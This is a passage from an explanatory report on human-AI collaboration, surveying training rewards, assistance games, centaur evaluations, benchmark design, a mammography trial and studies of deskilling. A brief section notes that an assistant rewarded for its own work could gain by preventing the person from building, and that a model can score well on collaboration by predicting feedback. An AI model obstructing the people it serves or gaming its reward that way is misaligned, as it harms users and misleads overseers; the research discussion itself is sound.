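On a collaborative math task, accuracy rose to 79.6 percent, versus 74.1 percent for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain in coding, from 48.9 to 51.1, was smaller than the standard error of either score. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning collaborated badly even though it had the same simulated user and reward, so including a user in training doesn't by itself teach a model to work with one. In coding and writing, that model's conversations ended after the first program or draft.

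But the new method didn't really teach the model to ask questions, either. After training, questions made up 32.7 percent of its actions in writing, 2.9 percent in coding and none in math. When Zeng and colleagues pushed the model to keep asking, its scores fell. They explain that a math problem already contains all the information needed, while a writing request leaves most of the document open. That makes sense for these tasks, but it also means that a model can get better at "collaborative" tasks by predicting the user's feedback instead of asking for it.

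The penalty for effort may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. Without it, the model scored higher on math, at 82.2 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. Its messages to the user were also about 60 percent longer.

### Learning when to ask an expert

If a company has one expert supporting many agents, each question takes a noticeable share of that expert's time. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method called HILA, in which several AI agents work on the same problem. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's solution, create a new one or defer to a human expert. A correct answer earns a reward, and the penalty is largest for deferring and smallest for endorsing.

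Suppose a developer trains an agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.1 for asking an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.85 on average, so the agent should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 85 percent. If the developer raises the penalty to 0.3, the threshold drops to 65 percent. An agent that is 75 percent sure would ask under the first setting but answer on its own under the second, and one in four of those answers would be wrong. The developer's choice of penalty therefore has a large effect on how much work reaches the expert.

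HILA also saves every answer the expert gives and trains the model on it. As a result, the agents gradually stop asking:

| | Before training | Trained on when to ask | Also trained on the expert's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred, grade-school math | 29% | 26% | 17% |
| Accuracy, grade-school math | 88.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Deferred, general knowledge | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| Accuracy, general knowledge | 68.3% | 70.5% | 73.6% |

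Most of the improvement came from the expert's answers, and little came from learning when to ask. The "human expert" was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so no person took part in the experiments. With a real expert, the method would turn that person's judgment into training data and rely on them less over time. Yang and colleagues count this as a success, since a good system shouldn't still need help with the same problem after a hundred explanations. For the expert, though, the "collaboration" is a temporary stage in automating the task, unless harder problems keep arriving.

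### Assistance games

The hidden goal in CollabLLM resembles an older theoretical idea called an assistance game, in which a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The AI has to work it out from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a simple case in which someone is building one of two Tetris shapes and a robot has to help without knowing which.

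Both players try to maximize the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the shared reward at step *t*, which depends on what both of them do and on the hidden goal. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This gives the AI a reason to watch or ask before it acts. Suppose a correct block earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a block belongs in a certain place. Placing it now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the person's next move will resolve the uncertainty, waiting one turn and then placing the right block is worth almost 1 point. But a robot that always waits is no help. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants on a similar building task, describes the same trade-off, in which an early wrong guess can bring a large penalty and a late guess leaves little to help with.

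Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games mostly on toy problems with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created one in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build one of more than 10^400 possible houses without seeing the person's plan.

A standard learning algorithm failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the house and the person's next actions, and a planner then simulates different moves to find a good one. The assistant learned useful habits, such as removing the rest of a row when it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block.

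In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero cut the actions the person needed from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

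When the standard algorithm was failing, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could get more reward by preventing the person from building and doing the work itself. A company that judges an agent by the share of work it completes creates a similar incentive.

The shared reward removes that problem, but it gives no extra credit for the work the person does. A block earns one point no matter who places it. If the assistant knew the plan from the start, it could build the whole house itself and score just as well. The hidden goal could in principle include the person's wish to do some of the building, but in the Minecraft game it is only a house.

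### What these rewards leave out

| Method | What raises the reward | What lowers it | Who plays the person in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | Task success, an engaging conversation | Text the user reads and writes | GPT-4o-mini |
| Collaborative Theory of Mind | Task success | Turns, and text the user reads and writes | A larger open model, Qwen3-32B |
| HILA | A correct answer | Asking the expert, and creating a new solution | GPT-4o-mini |
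| AssistanceZero | Correct blocks, whoever places them | Wrong blocks | A model based on recordings of five people |

None of these rewards depends on what the person learns or still decides. If a model correctly guesses that the supplier is in trouble, the controller gets a good paragraph without writing any of it, and Collaborative Theory of Mind would give that nearly the highest possible reward. The company's report is correct this month, but the controller hasn't opened an invoice or thought about next month's costs, and may not notice when the model guesses wrong.

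*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) proposes six conditions for augmentation, such as lasting net value, meaningful human control, accountability, and people's long-term development, including their careers. Measuring task success and saved effort covers part of the first condition and almost none of the rest.

Adding another term to the reward is difficult to do well. If a developer gave a model points for each planning decision the user makes, the model could collect them by asking about minor choices such as fonts and headings. CollabLLM's interactivity rating has a similar weakness, since a conversation can be engaging without the user deciding anything important.

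Another problem is that simulated users can know more than real ones. A simulated user in CollabLLM knows its goal from the start, while real people often discover what they want as they go. In the math task from Zeng and colleagues, the simulated user has the correct answer and keeps giving feedback until the model finds it, which someone who needs help with math can't do. Zeng and colleagues call a study with real people the most important next step.

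Laidlaw and colleagues compared different kinds of simulated people with human subjects. After three minutes, the human subjects had built 25 percent of the house on average. Simulated people that tried to maximize the reward had built about 80 percent, and those that only copied recorded behavior had built about 9 percent. Simulated people that combined the two approaches had built 26 percent, and training with them generally produced the best assistants. If a developer trains a model on users who work three times as fast as real ones, it will probably learn to help at the wrong moments.

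Few developers can make such a comparison for office work. According to Ziems and colleagues, most simulators represent generic users or knowledge workers such as programmers, and leave out most people in health care, retail, logistics and the skilled trades. The companies that sell AI hold the most useful records of how people behave with it, and they rarely share them with outside researchers.

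### Rewarding what people can do alone

A reward could also depend on how well the person later performs without the AI. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with people learning to race drones in a simulator. An AI pilot and the learner steer together, and an AI coach decides from moment to moment how much control each has, ranging from the AI flying alone to the learner flying alone.

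The learner wants a fast lap now, but the coach's reward is the learner's expected score from this point on if the coach stopped helping. Wang and colleagues call this reward the "value of independence". Because the two have different goals, this isn't an assistance game, and the coach should sometimes let the learner crash.

To train such a coach, Wang and colleagues needed three things that the other methods do without:

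- **A test of the person alone.** For racing, this is simply lap time and the number of crashes without help.
- **A model of how skill changes.** They assumed that beginners learn most from small successes, that skilled people learn more from failures, and that established skills are harder to lose. They varied the learning rates so that the coach would work for different people.
- **A reward the software can compute.** Simulating the learner's whole future alone after every action would be too expensive. They used the change in the learner's simulated skill instead. Added up over a session, these changes equal final skill minus starting skill. They prove that under their assumptions a coach who makes improvement more likely also does better on the original goal.

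The study had 33 participants. After 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by 27.9 percent with this coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent with two other AI coaches. A small study of one game is weak evidence about accounting, but it does show that a developer can train an AI to improve how well people perform without its help.

Office work would be much harder. A drone pilot can fly dozens of laps in an hour, while a controller writes one report a month, and nobody knows how to simulate what the controller learns from it. A developer would need records of people's work with and without AI over months, plus agreement on what a good unassisted report looks like. (Experiments on learning could supply part of this, and tests of people and AI as pairs could show what the help is worth in the meantime.)

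The reward would also have to balance building people's skills against the quality of today's work, since an employer needs this month's report to be right. One option is to score today's work and add the expected quality of the work the person later does alone, multiplied by a weight the employer chooses. A weight of zero gives the usual reward for finished work. With a higher weight, the model would sometimes let people struggle with something it could have done for them, and some of the effort that CollabLLM penalizes would count as practice. Workers with a deadline may not want to make that extra effort.

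### Showing the work and recording it

Unger and Narayanan want AI researchers to treat collaboration as a set of technical problems, and in October 2026 they proposed an agenda they call tentative and experimental. Its goals include agents that show their intermediate work, training data that records how people do their work, and faster replies. *Human Agent Framework* (2025), published by Microsoft, similarly argues that AI is already capable enough and that what's missing is systems that can represent how a piece of work is changing, including its goals and how its parts depend on each other.

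Unger and Narayanan want developers of "white box" agents to train and test the agents' intermediate steps as well as show them to users. An agent may solve a problem so differently from a person that users can read its steps without understanding them. For the monthly report, developers could reward an agent for listing the invoices it used and marking the freight explanation as a guess.

Showing people an AI's steps may not be enough to help them catch mistakes, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. The added confidence could even make things worse, because people may check less the next time.

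The goal of faster replies conflicts with some of the training methods above. Collaborative Theory of Mind can write up to four drafts and predict a reply to each before the user sees anything. Its penalty for effort excludes these drafts because the user doesn't read them, but the user still has to wait. A developer who wants people to stay in the conversation could include waiting time in the penalty.

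The proposal about training data is the hardest to limit to augmenting workers. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing like software's public code repositories. A model trained on records of how experienced financial controllers investigate an odd freight bill could suggest what to check next, or explain why an invoice looks suspicious. The same records could also be used to train an agent to investigate without the controller.

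Unger and Narayanan warn that companies are already studying their own employees. They cite Meta, which planned in April 2026 to record employees' keystrokes and train AI models on the data, and they believe the purpose is to replace those employees. Keystroke logs also leave out parts of the work. A log can show that a controller opened an invoice and then changed the forecast, but not that the controller called the supplier in between. A model trained only on the log may learn to change forecasts without learning why. To teach a model to explain its steps, a company would have to ask employees for their reasons, and employees who expect the model to take their jobs have little incentive to share them.

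## Testing people and AI together

Developers test a new model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that produce a score. They use the scores to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the one they choose, so they tend to build whatever raises the scores. Most popular benchmarks test the model alone, with nobody there to answer questions, so asking one doesn't raise the score.

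Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, ran an agent on ten research tasks from such a benchmark. Without a way to ask the user questions, the agent scored 0.39. Given a tool for asking questions and some encouragement to use it, it asked one and scored 0.36. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 and scored 0.24. There was no user, and every question got the same automatic reply telling the agent to continue. Ten tasks are too few for the exact scores to be reliable, but a developer who chose the highest-scoring version would choose the one that couldn't ask questions.

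A model with a higher score can also be worse to work with. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people couldn't predict its mistakes. Suppose one model misreads only handwritten invoices, while another makes slightly fewer mistakes, but at random. A controller can check every handwritten invoice for the first model's errors, but won't know which invoices to check for the second's.

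Kulveit and colleagues argue that testing models without people steers developers toward building AI that replaces people. They don't measure how strong this effect is, and developers also make AI more autonomous because customers pay for it. But a company that never tests how people perform with its product won't notice when a new model makes them worse at their work.

### Centaur evaluations

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", named after the chess term for a team of a human and a computer. In these tests, a person and an AI solve a task together and get a joint score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect the tests to push developers toward augmentation and to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. The tests could also be harder and more realistic than existing ones.

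Whoever designs one has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarizes a test as

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing and L is the minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the AI's score alone, and setting K to zero gives the person's. Testers can then work out what an extra minute of human time is worth. Suppose an AI scores 80 on the monthly report by itself, 86 with ten minutes of the controller's time and 88 with an hour. The first ten minutes add 0.6 points each, and the other fifty add 0.04 each.

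A designer could use those figures to ask for the controller's help where it matters most, but an employer could also use them to cut the controller's involvement to ten minutes. So a centaur evaluation shows what the person contributes but doesn't by itself favor augmentation. The Stanford lab was still preparing its own evaluations when it published this outline.

There are serious practical objections to testing people and AI together. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI changes people's performance. The median study had 110 participants. One researcher wanted to study lawyers but could afford only law students. Another pointed out that when reviewers ask for results on a different model, researchers have to recruit new participants, whereas an ordinary benchmark needs little more than another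 run.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that not every version of a model needs the expensive test. Developers can screen models alone, test designs with simulated users, and save real participants for systems close to release. Funding also seems to be available for urgent questions, since seven of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews looked at whether AI could help someone cause serious harm.

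People also vary a lot, including in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from it at first but to do much better after six months of practice. Testers can account for some of this variation by having each participant work both with and without the AI, and by recording how much experience each has.

The hardest problem to fix is that results go out of date. Partway through planning its study, one team noticed that its chosen model had started refusing more requests, although the model's name hadn't changed. A developer can prevent this by giving researchers a fixed version, but that version can still be out of date by the time the study appears.

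### Two measures of a team

Suppose a company has 100 old freight charges and now knows the right explanation for each. A controller working alone explains 60 correctly, the AI explains 80, and the controller using the AI's answers explains 75.

The controller gains 15 points from the AI, which is augmentation. But the pair scores 5 points less than the AI alone, so they don't achieve complementarity, which requires the pair to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product makes controllers 25 percent better at this task. The employer could see from the same results that replacing the controller with the AI would add 5 points and save a salary.

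The pair can get fewer answers right than the AI alone because the controller doesn't know which of the AI's answers are wrong. The controller might fix 7 of the AI's 20 mistakes but change 12 of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones. The pair would then have 80 + 7 − 12 = 75 correct answers.

In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person fixes a share *x* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, then

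pair's score = *a* + *x*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves on the AI only if *a*, the share of answers the AI gets right, is below *x*/(*x* + *s*), where *x* is the share of the AI's mistakes the person corrects and *s* is the share of its correct answers the person changes to wrong ones. With *x* at 0.35 and *s* at 0.15, the person helps only if the AI is right less than 70 percent of the time. To make the pair more accurate than the AI alone, a designer has to help people find more mistakes or leave more correct answers alone, for instance by showing the evidence behind each answer.

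Counting every case equally can be misleading, though, so testers should weight mistakes by how much harm they do. If one of the controller's seven corrections concerns the supplier that is going bankrupt, it may matter more than all 12 spoiled answers. The employer may also want a person to be accountable for the report.

### What the experiments found

Before AI agents became common, the usual result looked like the freight example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

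How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. The pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent.

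Pairs of people and AI did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation. Most of the experiments also tested older systems that gave a person a prediction to accept or reject, so the experiments are weak evidence about an agent that a person can direct over several hours.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested programmers with a more modern tool, GitHub Copilot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 45 participants were all students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, and each did two tasks alone and two with Copilot. They passed 18.9 percent of the tasks alone and 31.1 percent with Copilot, and they were faster with it. The AI alone passed 0.7 percent. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

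This is complementarity, but Luo and colleagues designed the test to produce it. They accepted a type of task only if the main AI solved at most 5 percent of the examples and each of the other leading models solved at most 10 percent. They also included tedious work that would slow down anyone without an AI. The test therefore shows that pairs can solve problems that neither partner can solve alone, but not how common such problems are in a programmer's job. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later ones to solve some of these tasks alone.

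*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that people paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Experienced freelancers turned each job description into a checklist. An AI agent attempted the job, and a freelancer marked the result against the checklist. If the result failed, the agent could try again with the freelancer's comments.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of comments |
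|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the agents a second attempt without comments. With comments, the agents succeeded on roughly one in five of the failed jobs they retried, but some of those might have succeeded on any second try. The comments also identified the checklist items the agent had failed, and the second attempt was graded on the same checklist. Upwork, which employs the researchers and earns money from freelancers' work, had an interest in finding that people help. In Rabinovich (2025), *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, the company advertised gains of up to 70 percent. The largest relative gain in UpBench is about that size but amounts to 14 percentage points.

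UpBench also has no group of freelancers doing the jobs on their own, so it measures how much people improve the AI's work but not how much the AI would improve theirs. The freelancer has a smaller role than the person in CentaurEval, who still did the programming, and would now be paid for a few comments instead of the whole job.

### As models catch up with skilled people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives models and skilled people the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. They also estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach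 up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold during a study that takes nine months from its first participant to publication. Its findings on pairs of people and AI may be out of date by then, even if the study was good.

The formula from the freight example shows what better models do to the case for pairs. Suppose the controller keeps fixing 35 percent of the AI's mistakes and spoiling 15 percent of its correct answers:

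| AI alone | Controller with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 80 | 75 | −5 |
| 95 | 82.5 | −12.5 |

Real people would probably overrule a better AI less often, which would limit the damage. They would probably also catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because the remaining ones would be harder to spot.

Better models also make it harder to justify paying for a check. Yi and colleagues calculate when a more successful but more expensive way of working pays off:

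break-even value of the job = extra cost / extra chance of success

If a round of comments costs $10 and raises the success rate from 40 to 51 percent, it pays for any job worth more than about $90. If a later model succeeds 95 percent of the time alone and 97 percent with comments, the threshold rises to $500. These thresholds assume that a failed job is worth nothing. If failure does damage, the company should add the cost of that damage to the value of the job. Comments can therefore still be worth paying for in medicine long after they no longer are for product descriptions.

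People keep a clearer advantage over AI on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This advantage may not last, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

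A recent experiment at Meta tested what people add to one such task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks that would be difficult for AI, with different amounts of human direction. They then gave the benchmarks to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in creating them. A lower score means the agent had made a harder benchmark:

| Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
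|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own topic) | 98.0 |
| One sentence, on judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources, same topic | 65.9 |
| One sentence, on avoiding dead-end research ideas | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources, same topic | 84.4 |

The agent worked without direction only once, and on a different topic, so the first row is a poor baseline. The selected sources may also explain some of the improvement. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a third benchmark by splitting a run halfway and giving only one branch further human guidance. That branch produced the harder benchmark. The researchers expect people's contribution to change as models improve.

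Here people helped by deciding what to make and how, whereas the controller in the freight example corrects finished answers. This gives designers a reason to involve people early and to test them on tasks where someone still has to decide what a good result would be.

### Mammograms

A large Swedish trial shows that AI can improve experts' work while reducing how much of it is needed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have radiologists read their mammograms with or without AI support.

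In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first rated each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

With the AI, radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers (338 of 420), compared with 73.8 percent (262 of 355) without it, and raised no more false alarms. A cancer counted as missed if a doctor diagnosed it between that screening and the woman's next one.

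Radiologists in the AI group detected 76 more cancers but missed only 11 fewer, a 12 percent drop that was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers might have grown too slowly to be noticed before the next screening, or to ever cause harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers at screening, but weaker evidence that it prevents late diagnoses.

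Reading work fell 44 percent in the interim results. With two radiologists per woman, 100 women would require 200 readings, and a 44 percent cut leaves 112. If every woman still gets one reading, only about 12 of the 100 second readings remain. The AI has augmented the first radiologist and automated most of the second one's job.

Radiologists do many other things, so this doesn't mean that a hospital needs 44 percent fewer of them. But cheaper readings won't create much new demand, because the number of mammograms depends mainly on how many women the screening program invites and how often. A hospital with too few radiologists could use the time saved to shorten other waiting lists, while one with enough could leave a position empty.

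The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI. The comparison with standard care was the important one for patients, but deciding whether to remove that radiologist would require another trial.

### A protocol for a product team

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software, by giving real problems from open-source projects to people alone, AI alone, and people who work with AI either live or by handing tasks back and forth. A team building a tool for the monthly report could adapt this, with an extra group to avoid UpBench's problem:

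| Group | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Controllers with their current tools | Shows what the product adds to the way people work now, including any AI they already use |
| Controllers with the new product | Shows how well the pair does |
| AI alone, one attempt | Shows whether the controller improves on the AI |
| AI alone, with a second attempt | Shows whether the controller's help is better than simply trying again |
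| Controllers with another version of the product | Shows what a design choice does, such as asking for the controller's explanation before showing the AI's |

1. **Choose the tasks.** Use reports from past months whose outcome the company now knows, and include the routine ones. A set that contains only problems the AI can't solve will make people look more useful than they are.

2. **Assign people and tasks at random.** Have each controller work under more than one condition, in varying order, on different reports. Record how experienced they are with AI, and give them enough practice that the test doesn't mostly measure their first day with the product.

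3. **Plan for enough cases.** If the groups handle unrelated cases, reliably distinguishing a success rate of 75 percent from one of 80 takes about 1,100 cases in each group. Giving every group the same cases reduces the number. If that is still too many, the team can test for larger differences, but it shouldn't treat an unclear result as proof that the pair and the AI are equal.

4. **Measure more than the final score.** Have experts grade the reports without knowing which group produced them. Count the AI mistakes that controllers fixed and the correct answers they spoiled, weighted by cost. Record the controller's time, including waiting and checking, and who made the planning decisions. A short test without AI before and after the trial can pick up changes in skill.

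5. **Run it long enough for mistakes to surface.** For the monthly report, that means at least three monthly reports in normal use, then a check three months later on whether the explanations and forecasts held up. The mammography trial had to follow women until their next screening. Keep the model version fixed throughout, or at least record every change.

6. **Repeat the cheap part often.** Test the AI alone whenever a new model comes out. When its score gets close to the pair's old score, test the people again too, because they may also do better with the new model.

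The team should decide before the trial what it will do if the AI performs better alone. It could first give the controller a different part of the work, such as setting the questions the report has to cover or investigating the few charges where the AI's confidence is lowest, and then test that arrangement against the AI alone.

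## Keeping workers' skills while they use AI

People can do better work with an AI tool while learning less than they would have without it, or while slowly losing a skill they already had. Deskilling covers both the loss of a skill and the failure to acquire one. Neither shows up in a test of how well people perform with the tool, so each needs its own comparison:

| Effect | Whom to test | What to compare |
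|---|---|---|
| Better performance with the tool | Anyone who uses it | The same work with and without AI |
| Failure to acquire a skill | People who are still learning | Their progress in working unassisted, against that of people who learned without AI |
| Loss of a skill | People who already have it | Their unassisted performance before and after months of use, against that of similar people who never had the tool |

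Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do without the tool at the start and K₁ for what they can do without it later. AI's effect on skill is then the difference between two changes:

effect = (K₁ − K₀ with AI) − (K₁ − K₀ without AI)

Suppose a trainee controller can explain 30 of 100 unusual freight charges. After six months with an AI assistant, the trainee can explain 85 with the tool and 45 without it. Another trainee, who started at the same level and learned without AI, can now explain 60. The first trainee's unaided score rose by 15 points instead of 30, so the tool's effect on unaided skill is −15, even though the trainee lost no skill. If a veteran's unaided score drops from 70 to 60 after a year with the tool, while colleagues without it stay at 70, the effect is −10 and the veteran has lost skill.

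Fan wants K₁ to include new kinds of problems and tests after a delay, because people often do well right after practice and then forget. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what users can do on their own.

### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one of the few randomized experiments on people learning a skill in their own trade. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the developers as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

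The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, because a developer can easily fix a syntax error with a web search or an AI query.

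The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, in 23 minutes instead of 25, but that difference could easily be due to chance. (The paper also gives the quiz gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17.)

The gap was largest on debugging questions. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Some were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio waits for one function while it runs another, a topic the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people to debug. That is plausible, though they hadn't planned the breakdown by question type.

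Whether AI saved time depended on the details of the task. In a pilot with 20 developers, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because several developers in the other group got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints in the main study, and most of the AI group's speed advantage disappeared. The AI group did worse on the quiz in both the pilot and the main study.

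Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the developers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
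| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Developers were not randomly assigned to these ways of working, so those who ask why the code works may be more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well in any group. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent figure comes from two people.

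The seven developers who asked only about concepts took slightly less time than the developers who had no AI and scored about the same. Using AI this way may not have reduced their learning, but there is no sign that they learned more.

Some participants typed out the AI's code by hand while others pasted it in. Typing took longer but didn't notably change quiz scores, so a product probably can't protect workers' skills just by slowing them down.

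The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what the developers remembered a month later. They also earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and didn't need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because the user takes part less. That seems likely, but they didn't test it. Anthropic's commercial interest is less of a worry here than in its usage reports, since the company sells coding tools and the result makes such tools look worse.

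### Changing the kind of help

Shen and Tamkin varied only whether people had AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues also varied the AI's design in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practiced math with only textbooks and notes, and a second used an AI tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used a tutor with the same model but instructions to give hints instead of answers.

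Students who practiced with the open tutor solved 48 percent more problems than those who practiced without AI, but then scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without AI. Students who practiced with the hint tutor solved 127 percent more problems and did about as well on the exam as those who practiced without AI.

A school that looked only at practice results would have concluded that the open tutor was helping. Even the hint tutor more than doubled success in practice without raising exam scores. Bastani and colleagues assigned the tutors at random, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the results, which makes the trial the best evidence that design affects skill. But Fan cautions that the hint tutor may have caused a loss that the trial didn't detect.

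AI can also help people learn. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took part. Access to an assistant raised their scores on tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. Those who had asked for explanations gained the most. But in another trial, by Barcaui, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

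Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied whether people keep trying once the AI is gone. They paid American adults to solve fraction problems or answer questions about a text. Half had a chatbot that already had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes it disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone:

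| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| Solved after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved without ever having AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped without ever having AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence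 that people perform worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more easily.

The AI users may simply have had less practice, since 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels like more effort. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas workers might face consequences for skipping a task.

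In the second experiment, people again chose how to use the chatbot. Those who said they had mainly used it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI.

### Changing the price of help

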